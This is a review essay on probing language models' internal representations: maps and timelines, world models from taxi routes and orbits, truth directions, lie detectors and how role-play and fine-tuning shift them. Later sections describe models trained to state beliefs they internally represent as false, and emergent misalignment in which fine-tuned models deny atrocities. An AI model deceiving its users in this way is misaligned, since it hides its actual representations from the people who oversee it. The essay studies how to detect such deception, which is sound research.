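In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2, a family of base models from Meta, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. They also trained probes to predict dates, including the years when 37,539 historical figures died. On names that the probes had not seen, those for the largest model reached an R² of 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death. The R² was only 0.36 for locations within New York City, many of which are obscure.

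Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a network could produce such a score without a map. If it encoded only which country each place is in, the probe could learn where the countries are from its labels and put every place in the middle of the right one. They tested this by leaving a whole country out of the probe's training data. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a measure where random guesses score 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not at the right spot, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence that the model itself encodes location.

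Part of the map was already available in the words. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarize which words tend to occur near a given word and stay the same in every context. No network read the place names, but the vectors for the words in a name still gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death.

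Llama-2 did considerably better, but Barenholtz found that its advantage came mostly from getting the country or century right. Within a country or century, both methods ordered things poorly. Some of the advantage also came from identifying which place or person a name refers to. When Barenholtz gave each Wikipedia article its own static vector, these vectors matched the smallest Llama-2 on years of death and Pythia-2.8B, another language model, on places.

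*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation for how maps and timelines arise in model representations. How often two place names occur together depends mostly on how far apart the places are, and the same is true of words for times. The paper proves that this pattern is enough to produce maps and timelines in word vectors, and finds that its predictions also hold for larger language models.

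People mention neighboring towns together partly because the towns are close to each other, so their writing carries information about geography, and a map recovered from a network trained on it can still be accurate. But recovering a map with a probe doesn't show whether the network represents where places are or which places people write about in similar ways. To find out, we need cases where the two differ, such as places that are far apart but written about similarly. Cayenne, the capital of French Guiana, shares a language, a currency and a government with Paris, but is about 7,000 kilometers away in South America. If a network encodes only associations between words, the recovered map should place Cayenne too close to France.

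Another useful test would be to change the encoded location and check whether the model's answers about distances, time zones and climate all change to match. Gurnee and Tegmark intervened on individual neurons that respond to place or date. Barenholtz's comparison covers only what probes can extract, so it doesn't address that evidence.

### Traits and feelings

Probes for facts about people face the same difficulty. Barenholtz discusses an experiment in which Sofroniew and colleagues used activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to predict which emotion a character in a story feels. The instructions for writing the stories banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms. Barenholtz tried static word vectors on stories that another model had written from the same instructions, covering twelve emotions. Given a story about the target emotion and a story about a different one, the vectors ranked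 the first higher 84 to 88 percent of the time. Stories about grief apparently share a lot of vocabulary even when the word "grief" never appears.

These probes also concern the characters, not the author. A character's grief is part of the story, and the author may not have felt it. So even if a network represents that grief, this is evidence about its model of the story's world.

A probe for a writer's age, education or politics would need similar checks, because it could recover these traits from slang and spelling alone. A network that had inferred an author should also use the trait to predict what that person writes about other subjects. If researchers changed the encoded age from 20 to 70, the predictions about the writer's childhood and favorite music should change along with the slang. The network trained on Amazon reviews, which Andreas describes, meets part of this standard, since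 changing one neuron changed the sentiment of the reviews it wrote. Karvonen's network meets part of it for skill. But both networks learned from a single kind of text, and the trait is closely tied to that text's purpose.

### Streets that don't exist

A network may model the underlying system poorly even when a probe finds the right variable. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) begins with a simple game that shows why legal predictions are weak evidence of a world model. Players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that always gives every column the same probability makes a legal prediction in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

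Vafa and colleagues propose two stricter tests, which resemble the grouping of histories in computational mechanics. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network allows the continuations that distinguish them. A perfect model would score 1 on both.

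They applied these tests to transformers trained on Manhattan routes, written as compass directions, between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Some routes were the shortest possible, some were the shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and some were random walks. In all three cases, the transformers' top prediction was a legal turn nearly every time.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours |
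|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 31 million | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path on 97 percent of trips it had not seen, and a probe could usually recover the current location from the network's internal state. But the network often failed to treat two ways of reaching the same intersection as equivalent, and a few forced detours were enough to make it produce impossible routes. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's routes. Even this map contained streets with impossible orientations and streets that would have to pass over others.

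These results suggest that whether a network learns the world or the author depends partly on how the author behaves. A driver who always takes the shortest route reveals very little about streets the driver never uses, and a network can predict that driver well by learning the driver's habits. A random walker has no habits to learn, so only the map helps. Similarly, Othello-GPT did well on both tests when trained on random games and badly when trained on championship games.

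The amount of data could also explain this, since the random datasets were much larger. Karvonen suspected that the championship network had seen too few games, and the success of the chess networks supports this. But the taxi experiment had more than ten times as many routes with traffic as plain shortest routes, and the network trained on the routes with traffic was much larger, yet it did no better. Variety in the text therefore seems to matter as well as quantity, which is relevant to language models because human authors nearly always have aims.

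Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in large language models of the time. GPT-4 solved all of their seating puzzles in which the clues settled the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and its compression score was only 0.21.

### Orbits without gravity

A network might encode a system well enough for the task it was trained on and still not use that knowledge for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test this by training a network further on small new tasks and examining how it generalizes. They first trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, which it did almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force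 is

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network's predictions were poor. When Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described them, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the force depended only on cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

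This test may be harsher than it looks. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's own mass, but that mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun. A record of orbits therefore contains little information about the planet's mass, and a network can't learn the force from orbits without that information.

The Othello version avoids this problem. Vafa and colleagues took networks that could already predict moves and trained them to output the whole board. The networks often produced boards that were wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the true ones. An ideal predictor would distinguish between such boards, because they can lead to different games later. This doesn't contradict the probe that read the board with 99.6 percent accuracy, because the activations can contain information about the board even if the network relies on something cruder when it learns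 a new task.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure with orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. The network therefore started with no information about which intervals were close together, and it never fully learned this. Without accurate distances, it could hardly compute the force of gravity, which depends on them.

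Liu and colleagues gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training to keep small errors from building up. With a long record of past positions, the networks fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued along it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. With only the most recent positions, they formed representations of Newton's forces instead. An ellipse is also a model of the world, and a good one for predicting the next position. The networks that failed to find gravity may therefore have been modeling the planets, but in a way that was no use for calculating forces.

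## Do truth probes find what is true or what a speaker would call true?

A probe for the state of a chessboard looks for one kind of fact. Some researchers have looked more generally for a direction in a network's activations that separates true statements from false ones on any subject. If a language model has such a truth direction, it would seem to represent more than what people write. But for nearly all the statements researchers have used, sorting by truth gives the same result as sorting by what a well-informed writer would say.

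### Finding a direction with labels

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". To find where Llama-2 might store its classification of a statement as true or false, they gave it a prompt that asked for "true" or "false" and ended with the claim that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced its activations, one position and one layer at a time, with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Replacing the activations over the statement's last word and full stop moved the answer toward "true".

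They next collected the activations at the full stop for many labeled statements. If μ⁺ is the average for the true statements and μ⁻ the average for the false ones, the truth direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A new statement with activations x gets the score σ(θ · x), where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Other methods fit a flat boundary between the two groups and take the direction perpendicular to it, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) explains.

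In the two larger Llama-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95 percent accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark also added the probe direction θ to the activations for false statements and subtracted it for true ones. On their scale of the effect, 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labeled false statements "true" as confidently as it did true statements, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 on Spanish words for getting false statements labeled true and 0.97 for the reverse. Directions from logistic regression, a standard way to fit a probe, classified the statements about as well but scored only 0.33 and 0.52. So the most accurate probe need not be the one that finds what the model uses.

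### Finding one without labels

Labels are a problem if we want to know what a model has worked out that people haven't, as with the diamond in the vault. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore searched for a truth direction without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then fits a probe p that makes this loss as small as possible, averaged over the questions:

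L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The left term is zero when the probabilities of the two answers add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving every answer a probability of 0.5, so the loss includes the right term, which is small only when one of the two probabilities is near zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to decide without labels.

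Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the probe's accuracy stayed about the same (82.1 percent before and 83.8 after), as we would hope if it detects what is true rather than what text is likely to come next. However, the wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

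### What else a probe could track

A probe will use anything that separates the two groups of statements. Several other properties usually go together with truth but can come apart from it:

| Property | A case where it differs from truth |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of the sentence | "The city of Paris is not in France" ends with a likely word but is false |
| Common belief | Many people think that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis |
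| The view of someone in the text | Alice calls a hostile film review positive |
| Coherence with the context | After several false answers, another false one fits |
| Obedience to an instruction | The right answer is in the wrong kind of brackets |

Marks and Tegmark used negated statements to test whether likelihood could explain what truth probes detect. Llama-2 assigns France a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in", because the two names so often occur together. For negated statements about Spanish words, likelihood and truth had a correlation of −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also trained a separate probe to tell likely from unlikely endings in text that stated no facts, and it did worse than chance at detecting truth in these negated statements. The activations therefore contain information about truth that likelihood doesn't explain.

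Negation caused more trouble for earlier probes. Schouten and colleagues report that when Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the work of Burns and colleagues and of Azaria and Mitchell, the probes didn't generalize to negated statements, even when the training data included some. A probe that labels both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true may only be detecting that the two names belong together.

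This failure seems to depend partly on the data and the model. Marks and Tegmark found that in one middle layer of the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and their negations along a nearly perpendicular one. In later layers the two directions lined up. Probes trained on both kinds of statement generalized better, especially to other negated statements.

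Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a conceptual objection that better data doesn't answer: consistency can't single out truth. Common belief is roughly consistent too, since people who think that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis also reject the claim that it doesn't. Marks and Tegmark concede that they can't separate truth from common belief, because they used only uncontroversial statements. Some of their statements do rule out the cruder explanation that a probe only recognizes familiar sentences. For example, probably nobody had ever written that the Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". But anyone who knows Spanish would agree with that statement, so a probe that gets it right could still be tracking what speakers would call true.

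### Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved the objection about consistency in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes-or-no property h of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, setting p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h gives two probabilities that add up to one, one of which is always zero, so the loss is zero, its lowest possible value. A simple probe may not be able to compute h, but the loss doesn't favor truth over any other property that the probe can compute. In practice, the search tends to find the most prominent feature in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise notes that once the method has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent feature needn't be knowledge.

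Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Unsupervised probes on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, did no better than chance at classifying the reviews as positive or negative. Many instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the random words with an opinion. Their prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and included her opinion that the review was positive or negative, which was chosen at random. The probes now recovered Alice's opinion and mostly not the sentiment of the review. They point out that this doesn't prove the probes had found a representation of what Alice thinks. The probes could have been detecting whether the word "positive" occurred twice.

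Another version avoids this problem by never stating Alice's answer. She sorts texts by topic but deliberately mislabels every text about a company because she dislikes capitalism. Given a new text about a company, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search predicted her wrong answer, although they did well on other topics. All of these probes were trained on the same data, and only their random starting values determined which answer they found. Other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right topic. The activations therefore seem to contain both the topic and what Alice would say about it.

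Labels can make the choice less arbitrary, and a probe trained with them worked well in all these experiments. Researchers can also train separate probes for the two perspectives. Schouten and colleagues describe a study by Zhu and colleagues (2024) that used short stories whose main character might be mistaken. Linear probes accurately recovered both whether a statement was true in the story and whether the character believed it. A design like this, which varies truth and belief separately, can separate facts from a speaker's opinions, but only for facts that the story supplies.

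### Sensitivity to context

Many sentences can't be judged true or false without context, so a good truth probe should respond to the text before a sentence. Schouten and colleagues tested this with school science questions, such as whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. Before an answer, they gave the model relevant facts, in this case about hemispheres and seasons. In the smallest Llama-2 model, one probe trained on answers without these facts gave answers on their own an average probability of 0.50 of being true. This rose to 0.78 after facts that supported the answer and fell to 0.24 after facts that contradicted it.

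But unrelated facts, and even strings of random characters, shifted the probe's output about as much as relevant facts did. When the researchers trained the probe on answers with the relevant facts in front, the irrelevant text had only a little more than half the effect. They found no layer where a probe was accurate but ignored the context, so the probes don't find a fixed record of the facts. Intervening on the truth direction changed the probability of related answers by about ten percentage points at most.

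The probes also responded to whether the text called a fact correct or incorrect. In the later layers of another model, OLMo, this effect was much larger after training to follow instructions. Schouten and colleagues suggest that such training makes a model more likely to represent what the text asserts as true, even when this conflicts with the model's own evaluation.

### Truthful personas

Why would a network have a truth direction at all, when nobody labeled its training text as true or false? Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that it comes from modeling authors. They add a level to Andreas's account of how people write a corpus:

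persona λ → author θ → text

Authors with the same persona have similar beliefs and writing styles. The BBC and the *New York Times*, for example, share a formal style and many beliefs. No author is right about everything, so a network has to connect authors who are right about different subjects to form a general notion of truth. The first part of the hypothesis is that a language model infers from the context whether the author belongs to a truthful or an untruthful group, represents this in its activations and continues the text accordingly. The second part is that the model can do this only if truthful authors have features in common.

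As evidence for the inference, Joshi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions. A probe on the question alone predicted better than guessing whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 65 percent. They also trained Alpaca further on truthful answers and tested it on unrelated TruthfulQA questions. Human judges rated 32 percent of its answers truthful before this training and 58 percent after it. Training on false answers instead reduced the share to 7 percent.

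Clues in TruthfulQA, where "no" is often the right answer, may partly explain these results. On a different collection of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers still lowered it to 31 percent. The evidence that falsehood generalizes is therefore stronger than the evidence that truth does.

Joshi and colleagues tested whether truthful authors need to form a group by making up a system of arithmetic in which each operator has two meanings, one of which the researchers call true. A symbol might mean addition to some authors and subtraction to others, so that "3 op 2" equals 5 or 1. In one version, authors A and B use the true meaning of every operator at least 80 percent of the time, and C and D use it at most 20 percent of the time. In the other version, each author is right about a different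 set of operators, so there is no truthful group.

The researchers trained small transformers on these equations, with each author's name in front. They then trained probes to predict whether the network would give the true answer, using half of the operators for training and the rest for testing. The probes scored higher and varied less when truthful authors formed a group. The group also affected the networks' predictions for an author whose use of one operator was left out of training. If that author had been truthful about the other operators, networks trained with a truthful group predicted the true answer. Networks trained without one predicted the false answer, matching the most similar author in their training data.

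Other probes could recover both answers to an equation, whoever its author was. They were 92 to 100 percent accurate for the true answer and 79 to 96 percent for the false one, far higher than for the answer to an unrelated operation. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the network computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the author. Such a network would compute both "birds are animals" and "birds are robots" before outputting one of them.

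However, nothing in this world makes one meaning true. In the version with two groups, swapping the labels "true" and "false" would leave the equations much the same. The network can learn that there are two groups and who belongs to each, but only the researchers' labels mark one group as right.

### Truths that occur together

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, derive a truth direction without giving the writers of the training text names or styles. They assume only that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that says the moon landing was a hoax is more likely to say that the Earth is flat.

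Their evidence from real text is thin. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, about 2 percent of the events that annotators were certain about had the label "false", and two events from the same article were both labeled false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record how an article presents an event, so an article that correctly reports that a strike didn't take place would contain a "false" event.

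The model they built from this assumption is clearer. Each training example names a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, for instance "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that has memorized the correct attributes can predict the last one better if it knows which kind of example it is reading. When there are many possible attributes, this reduces the loss on the last attribute by

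H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The gain is a whole bit if half the examples are correct, and about 0.08 bits if 99 percent are.

That small gain was enough for a one-layer transformer to learn a truth direction when ρ = 0.99. The network memorized the attributes within about 1,000 training steps, but a linear probe began to separate true from false examples only after about 7,500. At around the same time, the network became less confident about the last attribute when the first was false. No truth direction appeared in these networks when every example was correct. A simplified version shows how the network could compute this direction. As it reads a subject and an attribute, it adds the attribute it has memorized for that subject and subtracts the one it has just read. If the two match, they largely cancel out, leaving smaller activations. The network then rescales its activations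 to a standard length, which turns the difference in size into a difference in direction and makes its predictions more confident after a true statement.

Real language models show some of the expected behavior. Ravfogel and colleagues found that Llama 3 gave the correct word in a test sentence less than a quarter as much probability after two false sentences as after two true ones. Shifting its activations toward "true" tended to raise that probability again. The researchers don't claim that Llama 3 uses the same mechanism as their small networks.

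### Does this explain truth away?

Both accounts derive the truth direction from the text-generating process, since a network predicts text better if it can estimate how reliable the source is. The direction may still represent facts about the world as well as facts about the source. Similarly, a child who learns which mushrooms are poisonous by watching which ones her parents avoid learns something about mushrooms as well as about her parents.

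The networks of Ravfogel and colleagues must memorize the attributes before they can classify a source as reliable or unreliable, so their truth direction can't be only a label for a kind of author. But they memorize whichever attribute was most frequent in training. A network trained on the forum where nine in ten writers say that birds are robots would memorize "robots" and treat "animals" as false. In this setup, false statements and unreliable texts also always occur together, so a probe could be detecting either. A better test would have a reliable author make a single mistake. A direction that tracks the truth of each statement should switch to "false" at the mistake and back to "true" at the next sentence, while a direction that tracks the reliability of the source should hardly change.

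These accounts therefore seem to explain how a network could learn to recognize truth. The network can judge statements that nobody has made, such as the one about "nariz", by combining facts it has learned. But if all the reliable sources share a mistake, neither account gives a reason to expect the truth direction to correct it, and experiments with labels from those same sources can't detect that failure.

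### Correctness and belief

A probe that detects correct statements may not detect what the model takes to be correct. Farquhar and colleagues note that nobody has a well-defined way to establish what a model knows, as opposed to what we know. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines the assistant's "default belief" as what it consistently says when it has no incentive to lie.

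The researchers built three tests in which the false answer has an advantage that usually belongs to the true one. In the first, a scoring rule and worked examples make the false answer more likely. In the second, the model plays a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but isn't instructed to say so. In the third, the correct answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong answer follows it. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one test. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts that included answers that conflicted with an instruction, passed all three. But the researchers kept only questions for which the assistant's default belief was correct, so passing the tests doesn't show whether a probe tracks the facts or what the assistant would normally say.

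Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. On 31 other models that were only prompted to lie, detectors worked better the more capable the model was. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on the 13 trained models. A detector that read the written reasoning still reached 82 percent balanced accuracy on them, but partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that appeared in that reasoning.

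## What happens to a model's representation of truth when it plays a role?

When a language model plays a role, what is true can differ from what its character would call true. Suppose the model plays Charles Darwin in 1882 and says that light travels through the luminiferous aether, which physicists no longer believe exists. If the model's activations still represent the statement as false, its truth direction doesn't simply track what the character believes. Two studies from 2026 ran versions of this test, and their results seem to conflict.

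### Historical characters

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant model from Meta, play 15 characters. Ten were historical figures such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Each character was paired with 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed, and 120 on similar topics that the character would have known to be false. Since both kinds are false today, truth can't explain a difference between them.

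In some tests, the researchers only prompted the model, either with a description of the character or with up to 32 questions answered in the first person with facts from the character's life. In others, they fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 300 answers in character, or put it through Open Character Training. This longer procedure trains the model to answer in line with a written account of the character's voice and worldview, and then on the character's reflections about itself. When asked who it was, the model answered in character every time with the description, and 98 percent of the time after persona fine-tuning.

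Sturgeon and colleagues scored the statements with a linear truth probe trained on simple labeled facts. After fine-tuning, they retrained the probe on the new network and put its scores on a common scale:

calibrated score = (score − average for false facts) / (average for true facts − average for false facts)

A typical false fact scores 0 on this scale and a typical true one scores 1. After persona fine-tuning, falsehoods that the characters believed had risen by only 0.05, from about 0.38 to 0.43, while statements that the characters were right about scored 0.86. The starting score of 0.38 doesn't necessarily mean that Llama represented the aether, for example, as partly real. As Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, the probe may respond to something other than truth in these historical claims, such as how plausible they sound.

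They also tested behavior. They inserted a claim as the model's own reply, objected that many experts disagree, and counted how often the model stood by it. In another test, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. (A believer in the aether should expect light not to cross a region without any.)

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
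| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row concerns harmful falsehoods instead of historical beliefs, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

The model often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character. A modest character might withdraw any claim, and the description of Darwin specifies modesty. But after persona fine-tuning, the model defended 64.9 percent of the statements its character was right about, so it didn't give way to every objection. It seems to have played the part without treating the character's mistakes as facts.

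In an appendix, Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether the truth probe was just measuring what the character would say. They trained a second probe to separate falsehoods a character would have believed from those the character would have rejected. It was 95.2 percent accurate, so the activations contain this information. But its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. The cosine similarity of two random directions would typically be further from zero (about 0.023). The truth probe also gave the believed falsehoods slightly lower scores than the rejected ones (−1.10 and −0.97 in its raw units), while it gave 0.41 to truths that people of the era accepted.

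This is some of the best evidence so far that a network encodes "true" and "accepted by people of that era" separately. However, the second probe may detect Victorian-sounding topics and vocabulary rather than an opinion that the network attributes to Darwin. The result counts against a truth direction that follows the current speaker, but the truth direction found here, like those in earlier studies, could still track what well-informed people say today.

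Describing a character in the prompt lowered the truth scores for every kind of statement, but least for the falsehoods that the character believed. The same happened with the biographical facts, but only part of that effect was specific to the character. With facts from other characters' lives, the gap between believed and rejected falsehoods was still about three quarters as large.

Open Character Training went further. The trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did, and the probe's scores for truths that the character's era had rejected also fell. The size of the shift is uncertain because Sturgeon and colleagues report 0.124 both as the rise for believed falsehoods and as the gap between believed and rejected falsehoods at layer 30. Layer 56, where the gap was 0.201, is probably the better guide, because a probe trained on bare statements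 did no better than chance on chat-formatted statements in layers 24 to 30. When the researchers removed the endorsement direction from the activations at layer 56, 61 percent of the gap remained, so sounding like the era does not explain most of the shift.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model behave badly in response to unrelated prompts, which researchers call emergent misalignment (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the Llama model in the last row of the table gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 6 percent of the time, up from zero.

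Sturgeon and colleagues found that truth scores rose even for harmful falsehoods unrelated to medicine. Scores rose by 0.29 for denials of historical atrocities, 0.27 for praise of the people responsible, and 0.16 for conspiracy theories. They rose by only 0.01 for ordinary factual errors, such as the claim that Paris is the capital of Germany. The truth direction also rotated, and its cosine similarity with the original was 0.58, compared with about 0.97 after persona fine-tuning. With the original model's probe and scale, the rise for denials of atrocities was even larger (0.48), so the rotation didn't create the rise in scores.

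Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment changes part of its worldview. Training on 7,049 answers in the character of Ada Lovelace raised the relevant scores by 0.17, while training on the same number of examples of bad medical advice raised them by 0.44, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference.

But some of the "false" statements are value judgments, such as the claim that Hitler was a visionary leader, and a higher score for these could reflect approval more than a change in what the model treats as fact. The denials of atrocities are better evidence because they concern what happened. The behavioral rates are harder to interpret because the misaligned models also defended ordinary errors at high rates, even though the probe scores for those errors had barely moved. Much of the 56 percent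 may therefore reflect a general tendency to defend claims.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 facts about current events, one at a time. The more strongly a truth probe still favored the true version afterwards, the more misaligned the model was on unrelated questions (a correlation of 0.96). When the training examples came from a coherent story in which the false version was true, the model represented that version more fully as true, and was less misaligned for 11 of the 12 facts. In these experiments, misalignment went with asserting something while still representing it as false, which fits poorly with the idea of a changed worldview.

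The two findings could both hold, because they concern different statements. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues looked at the fact that the model had trained on, and Sturgeon and colleagues looked at unrelated claims about atrocities. A model could keep its knowledge of medicine, give bad advice anyway, and come to represent the views of the sort of person who would do that. On this account, the changed worldview would belong to a speaker too, but one that the model now plays without being asked to. (The persona selection model describes post-training in similar terms.)

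The phenomenon also seems sensitive to details of training and measurement. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that minor properties of the training data affected both misalignment and its apparent cure. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the responses. Domingues and colleagues add that measured rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. The rise of 0.28 may therefore not be typical. In Sturgeon and colleagues' smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, the rise was 0.15.

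### Changes over a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects of role-play in Gemma 3 27B, an assistant model from Google. They took yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", inserted each answer in turn as the model's reply, and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They then trained a linear probe on these activations to separate factual answers from false ones.

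An opposite-day prompt showed why such a probe needs a control. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and two examples follow. Gemma complied, and its accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0 to 11.8 percent. But the probe's scores also flipped, rating false answers as more factual than true ones. The probe had apparently found something closer to "the answer this situation calls for" than to factual truth. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day questions to the probe's training data, still labeled by the facts. To fit both these and ordinary questions, the probe had to find a direction that distinguished true answers from false ones in the same way even when the user asked for false answers.

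They summarized the results with a margin score. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ is the false one, then

margin = Σ_q [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Suppose the probe scores "No" to the question about sound at 2 and "Yes" at −1. The question then adds 3 to the margin, or subtracts 3 if the scores are swapped. A negative margin means that, on balance, the probe scores false answers as more factual.

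Lampinen and colleagues then inserted whole conversations that Gemma had not written before the questions. In one, an AI discusses its own consciousness. In another, an AI explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general facts but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. Before the conversation about consciousness, for example, the probe favored denials that the model has subjective experiences, but afterwards it favored claims that it does. A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had a similar effect.

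The most telling result comes from a scripted debate between two language models about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. The earlier speeches stay in the context when the turn passes, so their content alone can't explain why the scores reverse. We would expect this reversal if the direction followed the current speaker. Lampinen and colleagues likewise read the changes as role-play rather than changes in what the model knows or believes.

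Stories had much less effect than the conversations. When the model had supposedly just written a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, its scores for questions about the story hardly moved. They moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model that shared the model's name. People can write a story without believing it, so a model that follows the speaker should show this difference between stories and conversations.

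Gemma's answers changed along with the probe's scores. After the conversations, Gemma's accuracy was still 95 percent on general facts, but it fell from 86.4 to 36.4 percent on consciousness and from 77.8 percent to zero on chakras. The probe no longer simply tracked obedience to the opposite-day prompt, but its scores still roughly fit the pattern we would see if it tracked what the model would say in its current role. Lampinen and colleagues could not easily test whether these activations affect the answers, because they recorded the activations after the answer had begun.

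### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that Sturgeon and colleagues used settled questions. Many texts explain that physicists gave up on the aether, but none can settle whether a language model is conscious, so a conversation might more easily change how the network represents the answer to that question. This can't be the whole explanation, because the questions about chakras were less ambiguous and Gemma eventually got all of them wrong. But it had answered only 77.8 percent of them correctly at the start, so it may not have known the subject well.

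The contexts also differed in how closely they related to the claims being tested. A description of Darwin and 32 facts about his life have little to do with most of the 120 false statements that Sturgeon and colleagues tested. In the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues used, the model had apparently spent several turns making the tested claims or similar ones.

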